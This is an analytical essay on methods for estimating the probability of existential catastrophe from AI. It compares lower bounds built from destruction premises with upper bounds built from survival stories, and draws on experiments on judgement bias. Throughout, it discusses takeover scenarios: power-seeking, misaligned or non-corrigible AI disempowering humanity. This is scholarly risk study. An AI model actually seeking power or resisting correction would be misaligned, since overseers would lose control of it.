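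In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith shared some of the worry about splitting a claim into multiple stages, but thought that leaving it whole can hide how many separate things it requires. Another participant added that good forecasters often break questions down, because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events.

Yudkowsky's objection is therefore best read as a warning about the inputs to the calculation. The chain rule is a theorem, so splitting an event into stages cannot lower the probability that a coherent person gives it. The estimate goes wrong when the person judges a later stage without imagining a world where the earlier stages have already happened, or leaves out routes that skip a stage. Leaving out routes makes a lower bound looser but still valid. Whether the first error matters depends on which of the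 two methods is used.

### Opposite effects on the two bounds

Both methods multiply the probabilities of the stages to get a probability of doom, so underestimating those probabilities lowers both results. In a destruction argument, this only weakens the lower bound. If someone would put P(A) at 10% on reflection but gets 5% by conditioning carelessly, P(D) is still at least 5%.

The same mistake can ruin an upper bound. The moderate optimist's P(F) of 6.25% gives each survival story a 50% chance of failing. Suppose they decide on reflection that the commercial pressure that defeats a ban would also rush the work on alignment and monitoring. If they change the conditional chances to 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, the product is

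0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 16.8%.

The original 6.25% is then an upper bound on P(D) only if humanity has at least a 63% chance of surviving in some unlisted way once all four stories have failed. If that chance is 40%, P(D) is about 10.1%.

Careless conditioning can also make a stage look too likely. A trillion dollars of damage from power-seeking AI, Carlsmith's fourth premise, might shock governments into acting. Someone who forgets to assume that this damage has already occurred may overestimate the probability of permanent disempowerment, Carlsmith's fifth premise. P(A) would then be too high and might exceed P(D). In a survival calculation, AI that keeps improving might frighten people into supporting a ban. An estimator who overlooks this will overestimate the chance that the ban fails. That makes P(F) too high, so it is a looser upper bound but still a valid one.

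| Error in judging the stages | Product of a destruction argument | Product of failed survival stories |
|---|---|---|
| Judged too unlikely | Still a lower bound, but weaker | May fall below P(D), so it may not be an upper bound |
| Judged too likely | May rise above P(D), so it may not be a lower bound | Still an upper bound, but looser |

The preference for middling figures can raise or lower a product. The pessimist thinks each survival story has a 90% chance of failing. If the pessimist is too timid to write 90% and writes 70% instead, P(F) drops from about 66% to 24%, which may well be below P(D). The strong optimist thinks each story has only a 10% chance of failing. If the optimist timidly writes 30% instead, P(F) rises from 0.01% to 0.8% and remains an upper bound.

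Overconfidence has the reverse effect, and there is good evidence that people are prone to it. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes experiments in which people chose the more frequent of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. In one experiment, answers given at odds of 10 to 1 should have been right 91% of the time but were right only 66% of the time. At 100 to 1, 73% were right instead of 99%. A 20-minute lecture on probability and odds improved the results somewhat, but people were still too certain.

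Small amounts of overconfidence at each stage can produce a large error when the probabilities are multiplied. An optimist who gives odds of 10 to 1 on each of the four survival stories gets a P(F) of about 0.007%. If claims made with that much confidence are right only 66% of the time, P(F) is about 1.3%, nearly 200 times as high. A pessimist who gives the same odds on each of Carlsmith's six premises would claim a lower bound of 56%, which the same discount would cut to about 8%. Quiz questions about causes of death are a poor guide to the exact size of the discount for AI, but they show why Yudkowsky's willingness to use high probabilities needs support from evidence about each stage.

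### Fault trees with missing branches

The problems so far concern stages that an estimator can see, but other experiments tested how people judge what a list leaves out. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used a diagram of the reasons a car might not start. The full version had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief), plus a seventh for all other problems. Some people saw the full diagram, while others saw it with three of the main branches removed. Both groups read a warning that the main branches probably didn't cover everything, then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused.

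If people had allowed for the missing branches, they would have moved the probability of those branches into "all other problems". Slovic and colleagues later reported the results for students and for professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

| Group and missing branches | "Other" on the full diagram | "Other" if nothing got lost | "Other" on the short diagram | Share of the missing probability that reached "other" |
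|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

Most of the missing probability went to the branches people could still see. Students who saw the full diagram blamed the battery for 26% of failures, but those who saw the first short version blamed it for 43%. In a follow-up study, people who saw a short diagram also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start.

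Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved more than twice as large a share as students who saw the same short diagram, though the two groups of mechanics had only 13 and 16 people. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* later found a similar pattern: people who knew more about the subject showed less bias but still didn't adjust fully. AI experts might therefore do better than other people at estimating what a list of survival stories omits, but none of them has experience comparable to that of a mechanic who has seen thousands of cars that wouldn't start.

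Psychologists have offered several explanations for the result. One is availability, the tendency to judge things likely when they come to mind easily. Another is ambiguity, since people may file a missing cause under a remaining branch, such as a faulty ignition switch under "engine". A third, more charitable explanation is that people trust the diagram's designers to have included the main causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three by varying how credible the diagram seemed and by separately studying how people thought of causes and how they sorted them. They found strong support for availability, and found that ambiguity made the problem worse. People had clear ideas about what a credible diagram should contain, but credibility explained none of the shortfall in "other".

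For survival stories, ambiguity about how to categorize a scenario is less worrying than availability, or how easily the scenario comes to mind. Someone who counts a stalemate between AI systems as a form of oversight, and raises the probability of oversight to match, hasn't lost any probability. If they never think of the stalemate, their estimate will leave it out however they define the categories.

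### Why more detail raises a probability

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general theory of such effects in *Support Theory* (1994). On their account, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. "Death from an accident" and "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" are the same event, but the longer description usually seems more probable. Their experiments supported the predictions that listing the parts of an event (unpacking it) raises its judged probability and that unpacking the alternative lowers it.

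The theory treats a judged probability as a share of support:

judged P(X) = support for X / (support for X + support for the alternative).

Suppose that doom and survival each have 10 units of support in someone's mind, so they give doom a probability of 50%. Reading a list of survival scenarios then raises the support for survival to 15. Their probability of doom falls to 10/25, or 40%, even if the list contains nothing new to them.

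Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found the effect in doctors. They gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of the doctors estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half were given the same list with three more diagnoses added, including appendicitis. Both groups should have given the same total probability to everything other than gastroenteritis and ectopic pregnancy, but the total was 50% with the short list and 69% with the long one. The estimate for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

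In another of their experiments, 52 doctors in Tel Aviv read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each doctor estimated the chance of one of four outcomes:

- He dies in hospital (14% on average).
- He leaves hospital but dies within a year (26%).
- He lives for between one and ten years (55%).
- He lives for more than ten years (69%).

Exactly one of these four outcomes must happen, yet the doctors' average estimates add up to 164%. All four averages were also higher than the frequencies in published research. The doctors knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes, so they had little reason to take the question as a hint that their outcome was likely.

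The excess disappeared when there were only two possibilities. Among 149 medical students in Toronto, one group put the same patient's chance of surviving his hospital stay at 78% on average, and another put his chance of dying there at 21%. These add up to 99%, so asking about an outcome didn't by itself inflate its estimated probability. This is mildly reassuring for both methods of estimating P(doom), because each stage in the multiplication has only two possible outcomes. But the estimate can still depend on how much detail the author gives about each one.

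*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen and colleagues, for example, describes a series of challenges to each way of surviving. According to support theory, unpacking the ways a story could fail should raise its judged chance of failing, P(F). This would push the product up, which is safe if the product is used as an upper bound but undermines an argument that the risk is at least 5%.

### Catch-alls and one-sided lists

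The experiments suggest that people will underestimate the probability of a catch-all story, whose contents they can't see. An upper bound is still an upper bound after this error, just as it is when people ignore the catch-all altogether.

The greater risk is misjudging the stories that are on the list. The students' figure for batteries and the doctors' figure for gastroenteritis both rose when the list was short. Leaving out a survival story makes P(F) too high if the figures for the other stories stay fixed. But if people judge survival stories in a similar way, the omission will also make the other stories seem more likely to succeed, which would lower P(F).

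Suppose a longer list would have led the moderate optimist to give each of the four stories a 40% chance of success instead of 50%. The considered P(F) is then 0.6⁴, or about 13%. If humanity would survive in an unlisted way in 40% of those futures, P(D) is about 7.8%, which is above the supposed upper bound of 6.25%.

It is unclear how often this happens. In the car and abdominal-pain experiments, the answers had to add up to 100%, so the named items gained whatever "other" lost. The conditional chances of survival stories don't have to add up to any fixed total. This error is probably most likely when someone starts with a firm view, such as a 90% chance that humanity survives, and divides it among the four stories. The calculation then just returns the 10% chance of doom they started with.

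Adding scenarios on only one side creates its own bias. An author who lists ten survival stories, each with a 50% chance of success after the others have failed, gets a 0.1% chance that all of them fail. Another author who lists 100 independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 1% chance, gets a 63% chance of catastrophe. Either answer would be correct if the figures were well considered. But people are reluctant to give a far-fetched scenario a probability as low as one in a million, so each extra scenario tends to move the total further than it should.

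Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to break up broad categories and compare possibilities described in similar detail. They suggest that listing specific alternatives to a favoured diagnosis could reduce overconfidence. Someone estimating the chance that oversight works could likewise list specific ways it could succeed or fail before choosing a number. This doesn't guarantee the right answer, since the experiments show only that people's judgments are inconsistent, and a longer list doesn't always lead to a more accurate estimate.

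Estimators can also check the probabilities of specific outcomes against the overall probability. Kaufman gives the example of someone who puts 50% on a war, 50% on a war with Russia and 50% on a war with China. Unless the two wars would always happen together, the chance of a war must be more than 50%, so at least one of the figures has to change.

### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's premises

A similar check is possible for Carlsmith's argument. His 2023 paper *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reports the estimates of a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The forecasting company Good Judgment asked them to review his original report and estimate the probability of its premises. They put 1% on all six premises being true, compared with his 5%. The last three premises were among the largest disagreements. The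 superforecasters gave 25% to power-seeking AI doing a trillion dollars of damage (Carlsmith gave 65%), 5% to this growing into permanent disempowerment (he gave 40%), and 40% to that disempowerment being an existential catastrophe (he gave 95%).

The group's figures don't fit together. The last three premises alone multiply to 0.5%, so the product of all six can't be higher than that. To reach 1%, the first three premises would need a combined probability of 200%. Rounding could explain part of the difference. Another possible reason is that combining many people's answers can break the multiplication even if each person is coherent. Suppose that three forecasters judge two stages as follows:

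| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Forecaster B | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Forecaster C | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 18% |

Multiplying the median answers for the two stages gives 4%, but multiplying each forecaster's two answers and then taking the median gives 18%. Multiplying a group's median answers may therefore produce a figure that hardly anyone in the group believes.

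The superforecasters also estimated the risk more directly. They gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that roughly matches people across most intellectual tasks, would arrive by 2070. If it did, they gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Together, these estimates imply a 2.4% chance of both, which is more than twice their 1% for the six premises and almost five times the 0.5% ceiling on the product.

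The two questions are about different events, so the gap between the answers isn't necessarily an example of the multiple-stage fallacy. The direct question allows another 130 years for the catastrophe and doesn't require all of Carlsmith's premises to be true, so someone could coherently give 1% to the narrower event and 2.4% to the wider one. The gap indicates an error only if the forecaster thinks the extra years and routes to catastrophe add less than 1.4 percentage points.

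Conditioning on the earlier premises matters most for the 5% given to disempowerment. The forecaster has to imagine a world in which AI systems have already done over a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power in ways nobody intended. Someone who carries over expectations from the world of 2023 will probably give too low a figure. But 5% may be a considered judgment that people would respond effectively to such a disaster. A preference for middling figures can't explain it, because 5% isn't one. If careful conditioning raised it to 20% and changed nothing else, the group's overall estimate would rise from 1% to 4%.

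Carlsmith moved his own estimate somewhat towards the superforecasters'. A reader who trusts them more than he did can use their 1% as a lower bound on P(D). If the superforecasters did condition too weakly on the earlier premises, the bound still holds but is lower than it could have been.

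## Combining the two bounds into a range

Dung proposed using both destruction stories and survival stories and placing the probability of doom between the two results. He thought this would work even if each list of stories had important gaps.

The proposal assumes that all the probabilities come from one person, that doom has a single definition, and that each story guarantees the outcome it describes. No future can then fit both a destruction story and a survival story, so every future belongs to exactly one of three groups: those that fit a listed destruction story, those that fit a listed survival story, and unclassified futures, which fit neither.

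Let A now be the event that at least one listed destruction story is true, and U the event that the future is unclassified. All the survival stories fail (F) in exactly these two cases, so

P(F) = P(A) + P(U).

P(D) lies between P(A) and P(F). The width of this range, P(F) − P(A), equals P(U), the probability of unclassified futures.

Suppose someone gives 12% to the listed destruction stories and 70% to the listed survival stories, leaving 18% unclassified. P(D) is then between 12%, if humanity survives in every unclassified future, and 30%, if it survives in none of them. The midpoint, 21%, would be right only if half of the unclassified probability belonged to futures that end in doom, and neither list gives any reason to think so.

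Now suppose the same person thinks of a new survival story worth 8 points and a new destruction story worth 5:

| | Listed destruction | Listed survival | Unclassified | Range for P(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original lists | 12% | 70% | 18% | 12% to 30% |
| Survival story added | 12% | 78% | 10% | 12% to 22% |
| Both stories added | 17% | 78% | 5% | 17% to 22% |

A story is useful here to the extent that it reduces the unclassified probability. If a new survival story has a 20% chance of coming true, but earlier ones already cover 12 percentage points of that, it reduces the unclassified probability by only 8 points.

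The destruction list also limits how much the survival method can overestimate the risk. With the original lists, every survival story fails in 30% of futures, and a destruction story comes true in 12 of those 30 percentage points. So q, the chance that humanity survives in some unlisted way once the listed survival stories have failed, is at most 18/30, or 60%. With both new stories, it is at most 5/22, or about 23%. An estimator can therefore cap the catch-all without knowing what is in it, although Grossi doubted that anyone could put a figure on it.

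To claim that the risk is at least 5%, the moderate optimist, whose P(F) is 6.25%, needs q to be no more than 20%. The optimist could establish this by describing destruction stories whose probabilities add up to 5%, but those stories would support the claim on their own, so the survival stories would add nothing.

### Belief, plausibility and betting prices

Philosophers and statisticians use ranges like this one to represent opinions that are too vague for a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates such ranges with an urn of 90 marbles. Thirty are red and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportions, so the probability of drawing a blue marble is anywhere from 0 to 2/3. The 12% to 30% range above matches the probability of drawing a black marble from an urn of 100, of which 12 are black, 70 are white and 18 could be either.

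One can model such an opinion as a committee whose members each have an exact probability for everything. They all give at least 12% to doom and at least 70% to survival, but they divide the remaining 18% differently. The lowest probability that any member gives to doom is the lower probability of doom, and the highest is the upper probability. The upper probability of doom always equals 100% minus the lower probability of survival, so here it is 100% − 70% = 30%. The same subtraction turns a list of survival stories into an upper bound.

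Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed a theory that uses the same arithmetic but different terms. According to the historical appendix in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, "belief" in a claim is the degree to which someone's evidence supports it, and its "plausibility" is one minus the belief in its negation. In the example, belief in doom is 12% and belief in survival is 70%, so the plausibility of doom is 30%. The two beliefs add up to 82%, whereas ordinary probabilities for doom and survival would have to add up to 100%. The remaining 18% belongs to the unclassified futures, where the lists support neither outcome. Dempster and Shafer also had a rule for pooling separate bodies of evidence, but Dung's proposal doesn't need it, because one person judges both lists.

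The companion *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* explains how lower and upper probabilities can also be read as betting prices. Bruno de Finetti had assumed that anyone unwilling to buy a bet at some price should be happy to sell it at that price. C.A.B. Smith questioned this assumption in 1961, and Peter Walley built a general theory without it in 1991. In Walley's theory, the lower probability of an event is the most someone would pay for a ticket worth £1 if the event happens, and the upper probability is the least they would sell it for. Nobody could collect on a ticket for human extinction, so the example here is a ticket that pays £1 if humanity survives. Someone whose range for doom is 12% to 30% would buy that ticket for up to 70p, sell it for 88p or more, and do neither at a price in between, such as 80p.

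These theories allow for two different cases. In one, a person has an exact probability for doom but can't easily work out what it is. In the other, a person has thought about it clearly and concluded that the evidence doesn't justify any exact figure. The philosopher Isaac Levi thought the second case was the interesting one. The bounds hold in both cases, but Dung's description of a range "within which AI existential risk is located" fits the first better, because it suggests that an exact probability exists.

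The inputs may be vague too. If someone assigns a probability of 8–15% to the destruction stories and 60–75% to the survival stories, the safe range for P(D) is 8–40%. Its width, 32 percentage points, is the largest share of futures that could be unclassified given those inputs.

### Bounds on different events

Published lower and upper bounds rarely concern exactly the same event. They can still form a range if one event contains the other and the lower bound belongs to the narrower one. Call the narrower event N and the wider one W. Then

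lower bound on P(N) ≤ P(N) ≤ P(W) ≤ upper bound on P(W),

and both probabilities lie inside the range.

Suppose someone has a lower bound of 5% for catastrophe by 2070 and an upper bound of 21.6% for catastrophe over the next few thousand years. If both figures count the same outcomes, the range of 5% to 21.6% applies to both events, but it is likely to be loose. Destruction stories with a 2070 deadline don't cover later catastrophes, so those catastrophes count as unclassified when the question is about the next few thousand years.

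A lower bound on the risk over a longer period can't be combined with an upper bound over a shorter period to give a range for either period. For example, a lower bound of 20% over millennia and an upper bound of 8% by 2070 are compatible, since the risk could be 6% by 2070 and 25% in the long run.

| Lower bound applies to | Upper bound applies to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An event | The same event | A range for that event |
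| The narrower event | The wider event | A range that holds for both |
| The wider event | The narrower event | No range |
| One of two partly overlapping events | The other | A range only after a correction |

The last row is the difficult one. It applies to permanent loss of political control to AI, which seems to count as doom under Dung's 2024 definition but counts as survival for Cappelen and colleagues.

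Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a destruction story comes true by 2100, and 4 of those 10 percentage points are futures with mere loss of control. They also put the probability of catastrophe, on the stricter definition, at no more than 9% over several thousand years. Their lower bound of 10% is above their upper bound of 9%, but the two estimates are consistent because only the 10% includes futures with mere loss of control.

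They can correct this in either direction. Removing the 4 points gives a range of 6% to 9% for the stricter kind of doom. To keep the broader definition, they have to add the chance of mere loss of control over the whole period to the upper bound. If that chance is 7%, the range is 10% to 16%. In general, for two definitions of doom D₁ and D₂,

P(D₂) ≥ P(D₁) − P(D₁ and not D₂).

Anyone who wants to put Dung's 2024 argument underneath the four survival stories has to estimate that last term, and neither model supplies it.

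The stricter definition also leaves out a future in which people live on indefinitely in misery, but this omission may matter less. Cappelen and colleagues argue that such a future is hard to reach. If people control AI or coexist with it peacefully, they have little reason to end up at subsistence level, unless keeping control takes up most of their resources. If AI systems control people and compete with them for resources, it is unclear why the competition would stop at subsistence and not continue to extinction. They call this a naive model, but it gives some reason to expect that leaving out this future requires only a small correction. It doesn't show that the correction for loss of control is small, because people could lose control while remaining rich.

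### When the lower bound is above the upper bound

Dung suggested using conflicts between the two methods as a test. If someone's lower bound is higher than their upper bound, at least one of their estimates must be flawed.

Suppose someone accepts a lower bound of 10% by 2070 and an upper bound of 6.25% over millennia, with both figures counting the same outcomes. They have then assigned at least 10% to destruction and at least 93.75% to survival. Destruction and survival are mutually exclusive, but these probabilities add up to at least 103.75%, so the person's estimates are incoherent.

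Someone could easily end up in this position. Doubling Carlsmith's fifth premise gives about 10%, and the moderate optimist's P(F) is 6.25%. Neither set of inputs looks extreme, and a person who filled in only one of the models would not notice the problem.

The conflict could come from an error in either figure or from a false assumption. If a technical plateau can end in a slow catastrophe, as Vredenburgh argued, 6.25% may be a good estimate of P(F) but not an upper bound on P(D).

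If one person holds the 10% and another holds the 6.25%, they merely disagree. Groups in a survey can disagree in the same way. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked some machine learning researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and their median answer was 5%. It asked others how likely this was to happen because humans couldn't control advanced AI. The second outcome is narrower, so it can't be more probable, but the median answer was 10%.

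AI Impacts noted that because the two questions went to different random groups, there was "no logical requirement that their answers cohere". The difference might have been due to chance, or people might have found the more specific story more convincing because it matched how they pictured an AI disaster. A larger survey in 2023 again produced medians of 5% and 10%, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The medians still don't show whether any individual would have answered the two questions inconsistently.

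Passing the test is weak evidence that the estimates are right. Suppose careful thought would lead someone to a range of 20% to 30%, but they judge the stages carelessly and get 3% to 12%. The careless range passes because its lower bound is below its upper bound, although it doesn't overlap with the careful range.

The test is better at catching someone who is too sure of both the destruction premises and the survival stories, because their lower bound may end up above their upper bound. It always misses errors that push the bounds apart. Someone who guesses a lower bound of 1% and an upper bound of 90% will almost never fail, whatever they think about AI.

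### Blind spots and precision

Dung wrote that the combined method justifies a range for the risk "without any blindspots", even if either list omits important stories. The claim is right about omitted stories, because overlooked routes to catastrophe and overlooked ways of surviving both belong to the unclassified futures. The range allows for every possible division of those futures between doom and survival. The estimator doesn't have to guess their total probability, which is 100% minus the two listed totals.

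But if short lists of stories mislead people as the shortened car diagrams did, the listed totals will be too high and the range too narrow. Someone who wrote 12% and 70% might have written 9% and 55% after seeing longer lists, which would have widened their range from 12%–30% to 9%–45%. The method also can't detect a story that fails to guarantee its outcome.

There is some reason to expect a large unclassified share. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces quantified risk assessment back to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety, which broke accidents down into smaller failures and estimated the probability of each. Engineers in such industries can mostly say in advance how a system might fail, but the paper argues that this doesn't hold for frontier AI systems, which have general-purpose abilities and operate in open-ended environments. The paper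 is mainly about misuse and some kinds of loss of control, over periods much shorter than millennia. The difficulty can only be greater for a list meant to cover that long.

They also describe one way to search for missing stories. Assessors go through a system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it can access and what it could affect, instead of starting from familiar scenarios. They trace possible harms forwards from the system and backwards from the damage. This might turn up stories that neither list contains, though it would probably find more routes to catastrophe than ways of surviving.

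Dung also claimed that estimates become "increasingly precise" as people examine more scenarios. If the existing figures stay fixed, adding a scenario can never widen the range, but the range may narrow slowly. If each new scenario accounts for a tenth of the remaining unclassified futures, ten scenarios would narrow an 18-point range to about 6.3 points.

Some scenarios also can't go on either list as described. In a stalemate between misaligned AI systems, for example, people might survive or might lose everything they need to live. An estimator has to add details until the outcome is certain, and each added detail makes the scenario less probable. Dung preferred concrete scenarios because they are easier to judge, but a concrete scenario is usually less probable than a general one, so an estimator needs more of them to close the gap between the bounds.

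A new scenario can also change how likely the old ones seem. Someone who reads about accumulative risks might lower their total for the survival stories from 70% to 62%. If they leave their total for the destruction stories at 12%, their range widens from 12%–30% to 12%–38%, even though they have learned something.

The position of the range also depends on which kinds of stories people have looked for. In the example with the new stories, suppose someone's considered P(D) stays at 20% throughout. After they add only the survival story, their range is 12% to 22%, and its midpoint has fallen from 21% to 17%. If a field wrote many survival stories and few destruction stories, its ranges would drift downwards in the same way, and readers might easily mistake the drift for good news.

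### Ranges too wide to decide on

Whether a range is too wide depends on the decision. Suppose a safety policy is worth adopting only if P(D) is above some threshold. With a range of 12% to 30%, someone can adopt a policy whose threshold is 10% and reject one whose threshold is 40%. They can't decide about a policy with a threshold of 20%, and narrowing the range to 17%–22% wouldn't help. Even a range of 12% to 95% would be enough to justify adopting the policy with the 10% threshold.

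Being undecided is different from being indifferent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Someone who was exactly indifferent about the policy would adopt it if it became slightly cheaper. Someone who is undecided because their range is 12% to 30% would still be undecided if a small saving lowered the threshold from 20% to 19%.

Many decisions depend on how much a policy would reduce the risk, rather than on how high the risk is, and a wide range can still allow a precise estimate of that reduction. Suppose a policy moves 4 percentage points from the listed destruction stories to the listed survival stories and has no effect on unclassified futures. The range moves from 12%–30% to 8%–26%. The two ranges overlap heavily, but the policy lowers P(D) by exactly 4 points, wherever in the original range P(D) was. The estimator doesn't need to know how the unclassified futures would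 turn out to calculate this reduction, provided the policy does not affect them.

People sometimes have to decide before the range can be narrowed. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI to the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers warned of disaster without data from large statistical trials. It argues that risk managers often have to use imprecise, contested probabilities based on experts' qualitative judgments, because doing nothing is also a choice. If the possible loss is large enough, even a modest lower bound may justify acting.

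One objection is that this reasoning would forbid almost anything, since almost anything carries a tiny probability of enormous harm. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the claimed probabilities of AI disaster are far from tiny. That reply is much stronger when the figure is a lower bound, because anyone can get a high upper bound by failing to think of ways to survive, and a person who lists no survival stories has an upper bound of 100%.

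### Lower bounds read as estimates

When an author publishes only a lower bound, readers tend to remember it as the author's opinion. A participant in the forum discussion of Carlsmith's draft report raised this complaint about several organisations that write about AI risk. One example was a 2016 statement by Holden Karnofsky, who then led the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. The participant acknowledged that a low figure is easier to defend and may be enough to justify the action the author has in mind. But readers never learn what the author really thinks.

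Carlsmith agreed that understating the risk has downsides, but he thought that overstating it for the sake of caution does too. He wanted to separate what to prepare for from what is most likely, and said he was trying to give his actual best guess. But someone who quotes his 5% as his P(doom) ignores every catastrophe that falls outside his six premises.

Upper bounds invite the opposite mistake, as when someone quotes the pessimist's 65.61% as a probability of doom.

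The terms "lower bound" and "upper bound" also cause confusion. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models for a probability of AI catastrophe, with a "lower bound" and an "upper bound" marking a 90% confidence range. These bounds express uncertainty about an estimate and are not derived from a list of stories. Kauk also reports that the middle 90% of answers from 1,321 AI researchers ran from 0% to 70%. This range describes how much the researchers disagree, and some gave answers as high as 100%, but a headline could report it as "experts put the risk between 0% and 70%", which would look like one of Dung's ranges.

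Authors can avoid most of this by publishing a best guess next to the bound, as Lifland did when he reviewed Carlsmith's report.

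## Which way other published estimates err

Authors seldom say whether their estimate of P(doom) is an upper bound, a lower bound or a best guess. Readers can often tell by checking which futures the estimate leaves out and whether its scenarios guarantee the outcomes they describe.

### Futures counted as safe

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, sort all futures with four questions:

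- Does transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people, arrive within some chosen period?
- If it arrives, does it take over, so that it makes the important decisions and people can't interfere?
- If it takes over, is it misaligned?
- If it is aligned at first, is it non-corrigible, meaning that its goals can't adapt when circumstances change or a mistake comes to light?

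If p₁ to p₄ are the probabilities of answering yes, each conditional on the answers before it, then

P(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

The two terms cover destruction scenarios that can't both happen, so they can be added without correcting for overlap. Someone who answers 50% to every question gets 12.5% for AI that is misaligned from the start and 6.25% for AI that goes wrong later, a total of 18.75%.

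Growiec and Prettner treat the other 81.25% of futures as free of existential risk from AI. These are the futures without transformative AI (50%), those where it arrives but doesn't take over (25%), and those where it takes over and stays aligned (6.25%). Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that misuse and accidents would make the total risk higher. If moderately capable AI slowly ruined society in 2% of the first group, and misuse destroyed humanity in 8% of the second, this would add 1 + 2 = 3 percentage points and raise the total to 21.75%.

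Every future falls somewhere on this tree, but the estimate can still be wrong if a branch labelled safe includes catastrophes or a branch labelled doom includes survival. The formula assumes that a misaligned or non-corrigible AI always destroys or permanently disempowers humanity once it has taken over. If a fifth of those futures count as survival, the 18.75% falls to 15%, and adding the 3 extra points raises it only to 18%. The formula therefore gives a lower bound only for someone who accepts that such takeovers always end in doom.

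Under Dung's 2024 definition of doom, even a benevolent AI takeover seems to count. P(D) would then be at least 25% in this example, and would include "cornucopia", Growiec and Prettner's best outcome.

The paper makes no forecast of its own. It uses several sets of inputs chosen to match well-known people's published figures, with results from 0.01% to 95%, and warns readers not to attribute the inputs to those people. The close match is no evidence for the model, because four adjustable inputs can reproduce any figure. For example, answering 50% to every question gives about 19%, and so does a 100% chance of arrival with a 30% chance of takeover, 30% of misalignment and 50% of non-corrigibility.

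Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, keep a separate term for catastrophes that a main story would miss. They start with C, a disaster caused by AI on the scale of a whole civilisation, and let Q be the chance that humanity then avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. In the notation used here, their formula is

P(D) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(D and not C).

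The last term covers outcomes such as people gradually losing power without any great disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki give no numbers, but if, for example, P(C) is 10%, Q is 70% and the last term is 4%, then P(D) is 3% + 4% = 7%. Leaving out the last term gives 3%, which is a correct lower bound. As they point out, anyone who drops the term and calls the result the total risk is assuming that the term is zero.

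The full formula holds whatever the numbers are, because every existential catastrophe either includes C or doesn't. But Q is easy to miscalculate. Suppose that after such a disaster humanity has a 95% chance of avoiding extinction, an 85% chance of avoiding irreversible collapse and an 80% chance of avoiding permanent disempowerment. Multiplying these gives 64.6% for Q, but Sienicki and Sienicki warn that multiplying is valid only if the three are independent. Depending on how the outcomes overlap, Q could be anywhere from 60% to 80%.

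### Multiplying objections to doom

Hanania, in *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, uses much the same method as the four-story model of Cappelen and colleagues. He argues that sceptics need only one of their objections to be right, so even a list of weak objections can make a strong case. He gives eight, with probabilities that he says he made up:

| Objection | Chance that it is right |
|---|---|
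| Being smarter brings rapidly diminishing advantages | 25% |
| Alignment turns out to be fairly easy | 30% |
| AI seeks power only if someone programs it to | 25% |
| AI is benevolent | 10% |
| AI finds it useful to negotiate with people and keep them around | 10% |
| Powerful AI systems keep one another in check | 10% |
| AI research stagnates indefinitely | 35% |
| The idea of general intelligence is mistaken | 35% |

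Multiplying the chances that each one fails gives

0.75 × 0.70 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.65 × 0.65 ≈ 12.1%.

Hanania expects that further objections would lower this figure. A commenter on the essay concluded that the product is an upper bound on the probability of doom, since each objection, if correct, would rule doom out.

However, Hanania judged each objection separately, without assuming that the earlier ones had failed. He admits that some of them overlap. The claim about power-seeking may be one way for alignment to be easy, and the first objection is close to the last. If the third can be right only when the second is, and the first only when the eighth is, the factors of 0.75 for the first and third drop out and the product rises to 21.6%. Someone who doesn't know how the eight are connected can conclude only that the chance of them all failing is at most 65%, the chance that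 the one least likely to fail does.

He also thinks the case for doom would look weaker if he listed the ways to solve alignment and gave each its own probability. But dividing the objection into parts changes the answer only if their combined probability differs from the original 30%, in which case he should revise the 30%.

Some objections, even if right, also don't guarantee survival. If AI seeks power only when someone programs it to, someone might still do so. Hanania says that a balance among powerful AI systems could create dangers for humanity as well as opportunities. If doom follows in 5% of the futures where at least one objection is right, that adds 4.4 percentage points to P(D). Even if the conditional figures are correct, 12.1% would then be an upper bound only if humanity survived in at least 36% of the futures where all eight objections fail.

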